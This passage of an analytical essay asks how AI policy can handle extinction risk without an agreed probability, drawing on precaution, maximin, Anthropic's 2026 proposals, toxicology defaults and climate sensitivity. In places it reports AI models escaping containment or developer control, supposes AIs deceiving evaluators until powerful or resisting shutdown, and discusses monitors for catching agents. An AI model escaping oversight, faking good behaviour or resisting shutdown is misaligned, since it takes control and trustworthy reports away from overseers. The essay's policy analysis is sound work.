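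More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying from published estimates is a weaker explanation for this pattern. The more expensive models might contain better information about what AI can do, or their training might have included more writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and repeating the test. If the results then varied widely, we would know that the 10% had come from those estimates. If the results were still around 10%, someone would have to find out what evidence had led to that figure, and whether a person who began at one in a million would accept it.

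## The view that policy does not need a shared probability

In September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna publicly asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his P(doom). According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Khanna also called for a ban on AI that improves itself, mandatory liability for developers, and criminal penalties, without waiting for an answer. Many people who want to regulate AI similarly think the danger is serious enough to act on, and that governments can act before anyone agrees how large it is.

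### Weak and strong precaution

This view usually rests on the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protection against serious harm. Governments first adopted it worldwide in 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which applies it to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental harm.

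Article 3(3) of the climate convention, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, has almost the same sentence, with "should" in place of "shall". But under the article, governments should also take precautionary measures to "anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change". A government that did nothing would fall short of this even if it never used uncertainty as an excuse. The convention is also more detailed about money, with a provision that climate policies should deliver global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

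Both texts express a weak version of the principle. A government can't refuse to act just because the science is unsettled, but it can still refuse because a measure costs too much. Neither text mentions a probability. However, it is hard to tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the harm is and how much of it the measure would prevent.

Strong versions reverse the burden of proof, as some chemical laws do, so that whoever wants to introduce a product must first show that it is safe. Senator Chris Van Hollen applied this idea to AI in September 2026, after OpenAI reported that some of its models had broken out of containment during tests. He wrote that the company should immediately withdraw its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, from public use if it could not guarantee that the model was safe. Taken literally, that standard would also rule out every other AI model,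 as well as cars and vaccines, because nobody can guarantee their safety. A workable strong version has to accept good evidence of safety instead of a guarantee, and someone has to decide how good that evidence must be.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Tokson imagines government scientists studying a new technology that most of them believe is likely to be remarkably dangerous, though they can't quantify the risk precisely. He thinks few people would want the government to do nothing, and that AI is in roughly this position. Policymakers have already acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

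He recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a technology creates a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe. The table gives three policies invented scores, where 100 is a future with all the benefits of advanced AI and 0 is a future without it.

| Policy | If people can control advanced AI | If they cannot | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
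| Safety rules | 80 | −200 | −200 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours safety rules over no restrictions because −200 is better than −1,000. Nobody has to estimate the chance of losing control. But maximin also favours a ban over safety rules, even if that chance is one in a billion. Tokson doesn't call for anything close to a ban. His example of a small step in the right direction was SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

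Someone who prefers the policy with the highest average score does need a probability, but only a rough one. If *p* is the chance that people cannot control advanced AI, safety rules beat no restrictions when

$$80(1-p) - 200p > 100(1-p) - 1000p$$

which is true when *p* is above about 2.4%. A similar calculation shows that a ban becomes the best policy above about 29%. So a person who puts the risk at 3% and another who puts it at 25% should both choose safety rules. This seems to me a better case for acting without a shared probability than maximin itself, though it needs people to agree roughly on the scores, and it can't reconcile someone at 0.1% with someone at 90%.

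Strict maximin also gives no reason to adopt safety rules if everyone could still die under them, because the worst outcome is the same with or without the rules. Safety rules usually make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. Tokson's own argument, that regulation makes sense if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, depends on comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without regulation. We can make that comparison without knowing either probability exactly, but if the rules are expensive, we need some idea of how much they reduce the risk.

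### From ignorance to caution

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, points out that no one can yet make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. Those who tell him not to worry cannot describe a method that reliably controls even current systems. Because a mistake could be fatal to humanity, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is no danger, and he finds that most of the reassuring arguments fall far short of this.

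He adds that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place, and that nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every mental task. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought its abilities were decades away. A government that waits for the danger to become clear may therefore have no time left to respond.

Ignorance alone isn't enough to support this argument, though, which also needs a reason to think the particular danger is plausible. Nobody knows how to guarantee that the next generation of humans will behave well either, and hardly anyone sees that as a reason to stop having children. Bengio suggests that a person might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, or that an AI might develop this goal because staying switched on helps it achieve others. It would then have a reason to control or get rid of the people who could switch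 it off. Thorstad disputes causal claims of this kind. Bengio's argument shifts the burden of proof, but people who disagree about the causes will still disagree about whether anyone has met it.

Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the same logic would justify any precaution against it, however far-fetched the threat. Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a risk of 5%, which is not a tiny probability, and that the losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. He doesn't think survey figures are enough to determine policy, and trusts them about as much as economists' long-range predictions. But he still needs them, or something like them, to show that the risk isn't negligible, because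 somebody who puts it at one in a million can reject his conclusion.

### Precaution against precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong precautionary principle can forbid both acting and not acting. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may protect some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. If every choice that might cause serious harm needs proof of safety, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor delay it.

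Delaying AI could also do great harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he still wants to slow its development. He also worries that if careful companies stop, authoritarian governments will build powerful AI first. Nobody can prove that a pause would avoid these harms.

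The same difficulty affects maximin. Suppose a ban on advanced AI might leave people without a treatment for a pandemic, and we score that outcome at −300. The worst outcome of a ban is now worse than the −200 for safety rules, so maximin favours the rules. The recommendation changed because we thought of another disaster, regardless of how likely that disaster is.

Supporters of precaution can reply that Sunstein's objection barely applies to the Rio version, which doesn't require anyone to prove safety. They can add that a government can lift a pause but cannot undo extinction, although lifting the pause would come too late for people who die in the meantime. Sunstein accepts some special precautions against catastrophe, and he thinks maximin can make sense when the worst outcomes are terrible and nobody can assign probabilities. But he worries that removing a danger can also remove an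 enormous benefit.

Opponents of regulation face a similar problem. Aryeh Englander, a reader, pointed out that uncertainty also undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Englander didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and Englander agreed, provided they also help on balance if the risk is high.

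### How plausible the danger must be

A precautionary rule also needs a test of which dangers count, or it will apply to any disaster that somebody can describe. Tokson's "nontrivial" and the Rio Declaration's "threats" don't specify one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control. They propose a distinction that bears on the test, calling a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could establish whether it is.

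Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is like that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it was on course to hit us was already fixed, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation won't move it to 0% or 100%. They argue that for an AI to destroy humanity while pursuing a badly stated goal, companies would have to give it great power without noticing that it took instructions too literally. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would never be given such power, since its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

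However, if we have to act before we find out the answer, a speculative 2% risk is just as dangerous as a measured one. Astronomers could wait because they had seven years and measuring was harmless. With AI, the most informative observation may be the behaviour of a system that is already too powerful to stop. An AI might also behave well only until it has enough power, and so pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

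CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that AI agents have recently escaped their developers' control and caused security incidents. A rule against AI that escapes control would therefore address something that has already happened. But people noticed and survived these escapes, so the incidents are much weaker evidence about whether an escape could lead to extinction.

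### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to settle these disagreements. They also reject the usual method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, because the probabilities have no good basis and people don't know whether some policies would do more harm than good. They prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

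Compromise won't always produce such policies, because a measure that protects people in one future may endanger them in another.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals accidents and misuse | Reveals early signs of losing control |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful AI | Concentrate power in a few companies | Make it easier to watch the builders |
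| Releasing models for anyone to download | Increases competition and helps defenders | May put dangerous AI beyond recall |

Only the first row passes Englander's test. Other policies of this kind include research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and support for a free press. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views can support them. These measures are worth having even without agreement on P(doom), but a government still has to decide how much to spend on them.

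Narayanan and Kapoor's overall strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think that relying on a few models would create single points of failure, just as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. These are good reasons to want resilience against most accidents and attacks. But society can't recover from extinction, so resilience can reduce that risk only by stopping smaller failures from growing.

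They also recommend that governments cautiously promote open models and competition for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so the recommendation doesn't meet their own standard of robustness. Changing course would also be difficult because, as Bengio points out, a developer cannot fix a newly discovered flaw in an open model once people have copied it. Anyone who supports open release must therefore think the dangerous future is fairly unlikely, or expect enough warning to stop before releasing anything dangerous.

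### The burden of proof in 2026

Two proposals from Anthropic treat uncertainty differently. The first is a draft bill that Politico reported on 16 October 2026. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that threatened to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model.

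The AI policy commentator Nathan Calvin called this bar absurdly high. In remarks in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin notes that the government would also have to explain why nothing short of blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on the scale the bill describes. Past incidents therefore give a judge little evidence to use, though this doesn't prove the threshold is too high, since the power is for emergencies.

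Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared it to emergency powers over chemicals and unsafe workplaces, and agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* answers that mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. The fear of abuse also has some basis, since in June 2026 the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

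In the second proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right about that, but it doesn't make probabilities useless. A driver's chance of crashing depends on how carefully they drive, and insurers still estimate it. For AI, the useful probabilities would be the chances of disaster under each policy.

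Under the plan described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they began to train it or use it internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block it if the risk was unacceptable. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

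Anthropic has already taken a voluntary step of this kind. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Others want to go further. Eight states have asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

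| Proposal | Who has to show something | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government | An imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's waiting period | Whoever enforces the rule | That the new model is much more capable |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | The developer | That safety has improved enough to match |
| The eight states' lawsuit | OpenAI | That it has adequate safeguards |
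| Casar and Sanders's ban | Whoever enforces the ban | That the AI is superintelligent |

None of these proposals requires anyone to state a probability of extinction. The waiting period comes closest to avoiding the question, because tests can show whether one model is much more capable than another. But somebody still has to choose between 60 days and 600, based on how dangerous they think the next model might be and how quickly testers can find problems. The capability thresholds need a similar choice, and Amodei's essay proposes no values for them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the rules without being honest about the danger. Somebody independent would have to decide whether the assessment was good enough.

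The draft bill leaves the hardest judgement to the court. Suppose an evaluator reports a 90% chance that one model will help criminals kill 60 people next month, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that another will escape and kill a billion people within ten years. The expected death toll is 54 for the first model and a million for the second, yet a judge could easily find only the first risk imminent. To let the government block the second model, Congress would have to set a minimum probability for a disaster of that size. The judge could then apply that limit without knowing the exact probability, but would still need a credible way to tell whether the model's risk exceeded it.

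## Toxicology: agreed limits without agreed mechanisms

Chemical regulators often have to set limits on how much of a substance people may eat, drink or breathe when no one yet understands how it harms the body. Factories, courts and foreign governments routinely use those limits. A judge deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to use would face a similar problem. If people can agree on a number for a chemical without agreeing on its mechanism, perhaps they can do the same for AI.

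### Zero tolerance and the Red Book

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) that chemists soon learned to detect substances at parts per million and then parts per billion, so they kept finding traces that were previously too small to measure. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because rats had developed bladder tumours on a diet that was 5% saccharin. Critics objected that no person eats that much. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

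For many other substances, agencies did estimate the risk, but Bogen notes that they got very different figures from the same studies. One reason was that they converted rat doses into human doses differently. The FDA compared doses per kilogram of body weight, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared them per unit of body surface. A 70 kg person weighs 200 times as much as a 350 g rat but has only about 34 times as much surface, so the EPA's estimate of human sensitivity per kilogram was nearly six times the FDA's. The agencies also fitted different curves to the same data, and some reported a best estimate while others reported the top of the statistical range.

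Companies and public interest groups sued, and by the early 1980s federal risk regulation was losing its legitimacy. Congress turned to the National Academy of Sciences, and the result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. According to a later National Academies report, people who assessed risks had no generally accepted vocabulary until then. The Red Book divided the work into four steps:

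| Step | What assessors try to find out |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Whether the substance can cause harm |
| Dose-response assessment | How the chance or severity of harm changes with the dose |
| Exposure assessment | How much of it people take in, by what route and for how long |
| Risk characterisation | How much harm to expect, given the other three |

The National Academies committee also distinguished assessing a risk from managing it, which means deciding what to do about it. Managing a risk, the committee said, "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about acceptable risk and reasonable cost. If officials mix the two jobs, they can adjust the science to suit a policy or present a political choice as a scientific result. The committee wanted agencies to keep the jobs clearly apart, though not necessarily in separate organisations, and to write common guidelines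 for filling gaps in the science.

Those guidelines contain default assumptions, which regulators agree to apply where the science does not settle a question. In 1992, for example, the EPA, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a compromise on how to scale doses for body size, which treats a person as about 3.8 times as sensitive as a rat. Biology gives the compromise some support, since animals' metabolic rates vary with body size in roughly the same way. But its main advantage was that two agencies with the same rat study would no longer get different answers just because they scaled the dose differently.

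### Dividing by a hundred

The best-known default is the safety factor. Suppose the highest dose that causes no visible harm in rats is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators divide this by 10, to get 5 mg, because people may be more sensitive than rats. They divide by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The limit is then 0.5 mg per kilogram a day, or 35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult.

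Two FDA toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954. They had reasons for wanting a large margin but did not calculate the figure of 100, and they presented it as a good target rather than an exact measure of safety. Toxicologists later found data that made both factors of ten look reasonable. In the 1990s they also split the factor for differences between species into 4, for how fast the body absorbs and removes a substance, and 2.5, for how sensitive its tissues are. Regulators use these defaults until someone produces evidence good enough to replace them. If experiments show that people and rats process a chemical equally fast, regulators can drop the 4, and the limit in the example rises from 0.5 to 2 mg.

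Two toxicologists who disagree about how the chemical causes harm can still arrive at the same 0.5 mg. That figure is a dose at which regulators expect no appreciable harm, not a probability of harm. The calculation doesn't show whether that dose would injure one person in a thousand or nobody.

The method was also flawed because a careless study could make a chemical look safer. Suppose a dose harms 10% of rats. If 10 rats are given that dose, there is a 35% chance that none will be harmed. With 50 rats, the chance is only 0.5%. To correct this, agencies increasingly use a benchmark dose. Statisticians fit a curve to the results at every dose and find the dose that produces a small agreed effect, often 10% extra cases. They then use the lower end of that dose's margin of error as the starting point for the safety factors. A small study has a wide margin of error, so it usually leads to a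 stricter limit, which gives companies a reason to pay for larger studies.

### The straight line and the threshold

Cancer is harder, because a single damaged cell might be enough to start a tumour, and then no dose would be completely safe. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals at 10 mg per kilogram a day, and people take in 0.001 mg, which is 10,000 times less. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, people's extra risk is also 10,000 times smaller, or 1 in 100,000. Other curves fit the same result equally well:

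| Assumption | Extra risk at 0.001 mg | Extra cancers among 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Risk rises with the square of the dose | 1 in a billion | fewer than one |
| No effect below 1 mg | none | none |

No feasible experiment could decide between them. If a fifth of the animals would get tumours anyway, researchers would need about 13 billion animals in each group for an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 to be twice the expected random error. Studies of people have the same problem. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, and David Brenner, director of Columbia University's Center for Radiological Research, explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers are looking for a tiny increase on top of that.

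Regulators therefore chose a default. The EPA normally assumes a straight line if a carcinogen damages DNA or if nobody knows how it works. Radiation regulators make the same assumption, called the linear no-threshold model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (July 2026) that it adopted the model in 1991 "as a policy matter", because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold.

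So everyone who follows the rule will calculate 1 in 100,000, but they don't all have to believe it. A toxicologist who is fairly sure that the chemical has a threshold can use the figure at work while personally believing the risk is much closer to zero. Agreement on this figure is therefore weaker than agreement on the probability for asteroids, which people accept because they think it is about right. The figure is still useful because an agency can use it to rank chemicals, and a company can use it to predict how the agency will treat a new one.

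### When the mechanism becomes clear

Better knowledge of mechanisms can replace a default. Researchers worked out that saccharin forms crystals in rats' urine, which irritate the bladder and lead to tumours. This depends on features of rat urine that people don't share, so the tumours were poor evidence about people. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the requirement for a warning label.

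Toxicologists now set out such knowledge in adverse outcome pathways. A pathway is a chain of measurable events that begins when a chemical reacts with a molecule in the body and ends in illness. In a skin allergy, the chemical binds to proteins in the skin, which activates skin cells and then certain immune cells. Other immune cells multiply, and the next contact causes a rash. Laboratories can test for each of the first three events without animals. Under a 2021 guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, two matching results from these three tests are enough to decide whether a substance counts as an allergen.

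This resembles the step models of AI risk, but toxicologists could compare the tests with what known allergens had done to animals and people. They had seen the final outcome many times before they tried to predict it from the first step. Even so, they still don't know how much of one event it takes to cause the next in most pathways, so regulators have not been able to abandon safety factors.

Agreed methods are also useless without data, and the companies that have the data may withhold it. Bogen writes that toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" now in water supplies and people's blood, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence. American law later let tens of thousands of chemicals stay on the market without new tests.

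The European Union reversed this with its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, whose principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data before selling it. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. REACH is stricter than the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, but a company has to test a chemical without having to prove it harmless. Officials can then argue about what the results mean.

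### The American disputes over defaults

An agreement that depends partly on convention is vulnerable to anyone with the power to change the convention. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and the rule that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limit. He also told it to consider fixed limits below which it would treat radiation as safe. The aim was to speed up reactor construction, partly to power AI data centres. Bogen points out that the order was not a response to new evidence about cancer.

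The Commission kept the linear model in its July 2026 proposal, finding no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no suitable alternative model. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (a unit of radiation dose), well below the 5 rem a year that workers may legally receive. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) adds that keeping the model makes the new rule easier to defend legally, because the Commission reached the same conclusion in a review from 2015 to 2021 and there has been little new evidence since.

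But the Commission proposed to abolish ALARA and replace it with specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. By a common rule of thumb, each rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so a worker's extra risk is about 1 in 4,000 from a year's dose of 0.5 rem and about 1 in 400 from 5 rem. Both doses are legal, and ALARA pushed companies towards the lower one.

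The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and also telling drivers to go as slowly as is reasonable. The Commission says companies now feel obliged to make any reduction they can, however small the benefit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that companies will lose an incentive to protect workers and the public. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, and Texas Public Radio reports that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

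In the Red Book's terms, the Commission kept its assessment of the risk but proposed changing how it manages that risk. The distinction helps here by letting critics see that the dispute is about how much protection is worth paying for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects to the weaker protection while noting that the Commission confirmed the science.

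The dispute at the EPA is more basic, because it concerns who does the assessment. Since 1985 the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has produced more than 500 chemical assessments, which states and other countries also use. Its scientists handled hazard identification and dose-response. According to ProPublica, the EPA kept them apart from the offices that write regulations to protect their work from industry influence. On 27 April 2026 the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told those offices to do the assessments themselves. He argues in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026) that even these first two steps involve policy judgements, such as which safety factors to apply and which curve to use, and that each office should make them to suit its own laws.

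He is right that defaults are partly policy. He also has a point that cautious choices compound when assessors make one at every step. As an invented example, suppose they apply four factors of 10, each large enough for 95% of chemicals, though a typical chemical needs a factor of only about 3. If the needs are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor of 10,000 is enough for about 99.95% of chemicals. A factor of 1,000 would have been enough for 95%. Officials can't use science alone to choose between these levels of protection, but they should know which one they are choosing.

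Fotouhi's main example is less convincing. He reports the criticism that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. That gap could be consistent with a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. If the natural level gave one person in 100 cancer, an extra dose 10,000 times smaller would give it to one in a million, a risk regulators often aim for. Critics may reasonably doubt that the natural level is so dangerous, but the comparison doesn't prove that the value is wrong. Fotouhi also writes that two of the assessors' choices, the curve and the use of an upper confidence limit, lowered the value by a factor of up to five. Reversing both would still leave it at least 2,000 times below the natural level.

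ProPublica reports that Fotouhi was previously a lawyer for a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA replies that he has complied with his ethics obligations and that any change to a regulation still requires public participation. Whatever his motives, the new arrangement could bring back the problem agencies had before the Red Book. In *Adios, IRIS*, Goldhaber expects some gains in flexibility but warns that separate offices may again produce inconsistent assessments. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises that states must also decide whether to keep the IRIS values or develop their own.

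People can sometimes agree on a verdict while arguing about the number. In December 2025 the EPA proposed to drop the IRIS values for formaldehyde and base its short-term limit on eye and airway irritation. The agency still found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to health (Zaleski, 2026, *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*).

### What AI regulators could borrow

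Bogen thinks AI policy is now where chemical policy was in the 1970s, with immature measurements and with companies controlling much of the evidence. When a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much the result depended on the choice of test. She draws the lesson that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions.

Agreed defaults would be useful for AI even without an agreed theory of misalignment. For example, evaluators often can't tell whether a model behaved well because it has good values or because it suspected a test. A regulator could decide that such a result doesn't count as evidence of safety until the developer shows otherwise. Optimists and pessimists could both apply that rule, just as people who believe in a threshold can still apply the straight line. The rule would also give developers a reason to design tests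 that models don't recognise.

Toxicology's separation between assessing and managing risk also applies to AI. At present an AI company may estimate how dangerous its model is, decide how much danger is acceptable and profit from the release. Bogen wants policymakers and businesses to state openly how much risk they are accepting, so that the public can object. A European-style rule on data would help, since an independent assessor can do little if the company keeps its test results secret.

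Better measurement won't end the argument, though. Bogen cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought risk assessment tried to make precise what could never be precise and could become a permanent excuse for delay. She also quotes the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who observed that experts judge a risk by its size and probability, while the public responds to how outrageous it seems. So even a number that every expert accepted might do little to reassure people who never agreed to take the risk.

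Bogen is mostly concerned with harms that build up across many people, such as hiring software that keeps ranking some candidates lower. These closely resemble the effects of chemicals because researchers can compare people who were exposed with people who weren't, which they can't do for extinction. She acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect even for ordinary harms, because the physics of radiation stays the same while AI models keep multiplying, and a small change to a model can make it much safer or more dangerous.

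That makes tests harder to repeat. Toxicologists can give the same chemical to another fifty rats, but a result for one version of an AI model may not hold for the next.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of a dose. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to the danger, and that the model's capabilities are a better guide. But the danger also depends on how many copies are running, what they have permission to do and how well people supervise them. Toxicologists can predict a chemical's effects from the amount because they have measured what different amounts do. Nobody has measured how the risk of losing control of an AI changes when it becomes twice as capable, and there is no agreed definition of "twice as capable".

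The most important difference between toxicology and AI risk is that chemicals cause partial harm. Rats become ill at doses that don't kill them, and a dose that kills some rats leaves others alive for comparison. Human extinction has no partial form, and the nearest equivalents are incidents such as an AI escaping from a test environment. As with the engineering models, these incidents provide data only on the early steps toward catastrophe.

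### A safety factor for AI

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI regulators set limits with enough margin for errors in estimating risks and in preventing harm. It is hard to decide which quantity to divide to create that margin, and by how much.

If we applied the toxicologists' rule directly to extinction, the limit on AI capability would keep rising as AI improved, until a catastrophe happened. No AI has caused extinction, so the highest level with no observed harm is that of the most capable AI in existence. Dividing by 100 would permit only systems a hundredth as capable, but each stronger system that didn't cause extinction would raise the limit. Toxicologists avoid this problem by increasing the dose until the animals become ill, which shows them roughly where the harm begins.

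A margin makes more sense for a particular safeguard. Suppose tests show that a monitoring system reliably catches AI agents on tasks that would take a person up to 100 hours, but misses some on longer tasks. A regulator applying a tenfold margin would let the developer rely on the monitor only for agents that can't handle tasks longer than 10 hours. Here researchers can observe the failure, repeat the test and improve the estimate. They could also base the margin on how often safeguards that passed in the laboratory failed in real use. The rule would fit the advice of Koessler and colleagues, who want companies to rely mainly on capability limits because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

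This margin would not last, however. If the length of tasks agents can handle doubled every four months, it would go from 10 hours to 100 in about 13 months. A limit of 0.5 mg for a chemical can last for decades because the chemical doesn't become more toxic. By the time agents passed 10 hours, the regulator would have to insist on a better monitor or stop the developer from relying on the old one.

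To find out where the monitor fails, the developer would also need agents that can handle 100-hour tasks. Toxicologists give high doses to caged rats, which puts nobody outside the laboratory at risk. The AI equivalent of a high dose is a system more powerful than the public is allowed to use, and its testers don't yet know whether they can contain it.

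## Climate science: shared probabilities for warming but not for catastrophe

Climate scientists have to forecast what will happen to the Earth without being able to experiment on a second one, and people who study extinction-level AI risk have the same difficulty. Climate scientists have still used a causal model to largely agree on how much the Earth would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and even on how uncertain that estimate is.

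### Feedback and the long tail

Climate sensitivity is the rise in average surface temperature that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. Physicists calculate that the rise would be about 1.2°C if nothing else about the climate changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight.

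Suppose each degree of warming causes changes that add another *f* degrees. The first 1.2°C then adds 1.2*f*, which in turn adds 1.2*f*², and so on. If *f* is between 0 and 1, the total is

$$\Delta T = 1.2\,(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) used this formula to explain why thirty years of research had barely narrowed the estimates. In climate models, *f* is typically about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the errors follow a bell curve, *f* has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 0.52 and 0.78.

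| Feedback *f* | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | 5.5°C |

Overestimating *f* by 0.13 adds about 2°C to the estimated warming, while underestimating it by the same amount removes only 0.9°C. Symmetrical errors in *f* therefore give the estimates a long upper tail.

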